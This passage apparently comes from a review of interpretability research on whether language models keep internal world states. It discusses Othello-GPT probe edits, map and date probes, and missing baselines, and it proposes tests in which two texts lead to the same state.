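Researchers decoded nearly every square of Othello-GPT's board and edited single squares along the decoded directions. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when legal play could not have produced that board. No study of text-trained models in this section does all of this for one representation. The evidence that these models use what they represent is fairly good for binding, where swaps produce specific and unusual answers, but much weaker for maps and dates. The evidence that they maintain one consistent world state is poor, and the two studies that come closest to testing this found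 failures.

Larger models may still have such a state, since all of these experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters. A network trained on text also has less need to build a full state, because it can often look up an answer that it would have to compute from a list of Othello moves.

Most of the studies lack a baseline for how much can be inferred from the text alone. Li, Nye and Andreas show the value of this control, since guessing that nothing had changed accounted for most of their accuracy on single beakers. Gurnee and Tegmark report neither a probe on an untrained network nor a separate score for names that include a state or province.

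Researchers also rarely edit a model's activations along the direction a probe has found, or check such edits for side effects. If they moved Peru north on a model's internal map, they would need to check whether the model's answers about Peru's climate changed and whether its answers about Peru's language and currency stayed the same.

Almost no tests compare two texts that lead to the same state, though such tests would be easy to write. For example, "Put the watch into Box 2" and "Put the watch into Box 1. Move the watch in Box 1 to Box 2" leave the watch in the same place. A model that keeps a single record of what is in each box should give the same answers after either text, including to questions about Box 1.
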